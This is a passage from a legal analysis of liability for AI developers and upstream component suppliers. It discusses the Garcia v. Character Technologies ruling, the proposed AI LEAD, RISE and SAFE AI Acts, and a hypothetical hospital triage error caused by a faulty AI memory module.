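Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to the chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked at Google, where they developed a chatbot model called LaMDA.

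On May 21, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* continue. Judge Anne Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so her order does not establish any of them.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in it. Conway agreed with Google on one point important to researchers. If Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, she had not shown that Google supplied a component. Conway cited a case in which a generic drug maker had copied the label of a brand-name drug. The brand-name companies had not supplied a component merely because the generic maker chose to use the same label.

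But Garcia's allegations went well beyond published research:

- The founders had invented and first built the model behind the app while they were at Google, and Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.
- From May 2023, Google had supplied the specialised computing without which there would have been no product. In return it received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.
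- Google's own employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words, and Google had refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies.
- In August 2024, after Setzer's death, Google had agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to the company's model, and had rehired both founders.

Conway ruled that Garcia had alleged enough to treat Google as the maker of a component. Google's alleged contribution of technology went further than publishing research, and its computing services supported the claim that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Garcia alleged that the defect was the chatbots' humanlike behaviour, which led Setzer to read too much into their words.

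The argument about computing services is questionable. Under the comments on section 5, providing technical services concerning a part does not by itself make a supplier liable, and renting out computers seems further from product design than advising on a part. Conway relied on the "considerable level of involvement" that Garcia alleged, but Google might have defeated this claim once both sides had produced evidence. A Google spokesperson told ABC7 News that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*).

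Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google had learned of LaMDA's dangers from internal reports and had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. Researchers who publish a method and never hear from its users would have neither the knowledge nor the involvement.

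The order treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. *Winter* drew a similar distinction, although Conway did not cite that case.

Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, so one defendant had helped invent a widely used component. But the order did not rely on the paper. Garcia sued him as a founder who had personally written and designed much of the company's model and had directed the company's work. To bring him before a Florida court, she relied on an alter-ego theory, under which a court can treat a company and its owner as one if the owner dominates the company and misuses its separate legal identity. Conway refused to dismiss him for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence on this question.

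In January 2026, Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app had caused Setzer's death. The order is useful evidence of what a plaintiff has to allege against an upstream company, but other courts do not have to follow it.

### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would set liability rules directly, unlike state safety laws such as California's SB 53. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

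Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products, and injured people could sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also limit developers' use of contracts to escape liability.

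Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, took nearly the opposite approach in the RISE Act of June 2025. It would protect developers from civil liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI in their work. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that govern the model's behaviour, explain the model's known limitations, and keep this information up to date. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. Professionals would remain responsible for their own judgement.

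The RISE Act would be a reasonable bargain for errors that a professional can recognise from the documentation, but it would work badly for the triage error. Nobody had discovered that the memory mixed up patients, so the developer could have published everything it knew without helping the nurse. If the courts counted a triage nurse as the kind of professional user the Act covers, the patient would then have no claim against the company that could have tested for the fault.

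The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would suit cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, but a mistaken suggestion to a nurse might not count as an action against the patient.

The two Senate bills focus on developers and the people who use their systems, so courts would still have to decide which upstream suppliers count as developers. The Biomaterials Act is a more precise model for general components. Congress could similarly make a component researcher liable only for selling the component, helping to integrate it or misstating its specifications, and let courts dismiss other claims early.

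### The triage case in an American court

Suppose the triage accident happens in a state that follows section 5. The software firm again faces the greatest risk of liability, because it designed and sold the finished product. The argument that the medication list was only information would probably fail here too, since an assistant that picks the wrong patient's list is more like a faulty chart than a mistaken book. If the assistant had gone through the federal government's most demanding approval process for medical devices, federal law would bar most such claims. Most medical AI reaches the market by easier routes, and federal law bars fewer claims against those products.

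The model developer could be liable by either route. The memory might be defective in itself if the developer sold it for general business use and could, at little expense, have labelled each note with the person it concerned. If the developer sold it for one user at a time and it worked that way, the patient would need the second route and would have to show that the developer's engineers helped design the shared store. Answering routine technical questions would not be enough. Providing ordinary access to the model on standard terms should not be enough either, despite the reasoning about computing services in *Garcia*.

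The volunteers are not in the business of selling components, and the researchers published an idea. Both *Winter* and Conway's remarks about public technology favour the researchers. An optimizer's inventors would be even safer, because an optimizer never becomes part of the finished product. As in Europe, the memory researchers would lose this protection if they founded a company to sell the module. If the software firm hired them to design the shared store, they might also be liable for careless design work, regardless of what their paper said.

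The hospital and the nurse would face a malpractice claim. How the court divides responsibility among the defendants could matter as much to the patient as who is liable. Many states have restricted joint and several liability. In Florida, for example, a defendant in a negligence case generally pays only its own percentage of fault. Suppose a Florida jury puts the patient's loss at $1 million and assigns 55% of the fault to the software firm, 20% to the developer and 25% to the hospital. If the firm has only $200,000 and no insurance, the patient cannot collect the other $350,000 of the firm's share. Under the European directive, the patient could collect that money from the developer if the developer's component was defective.
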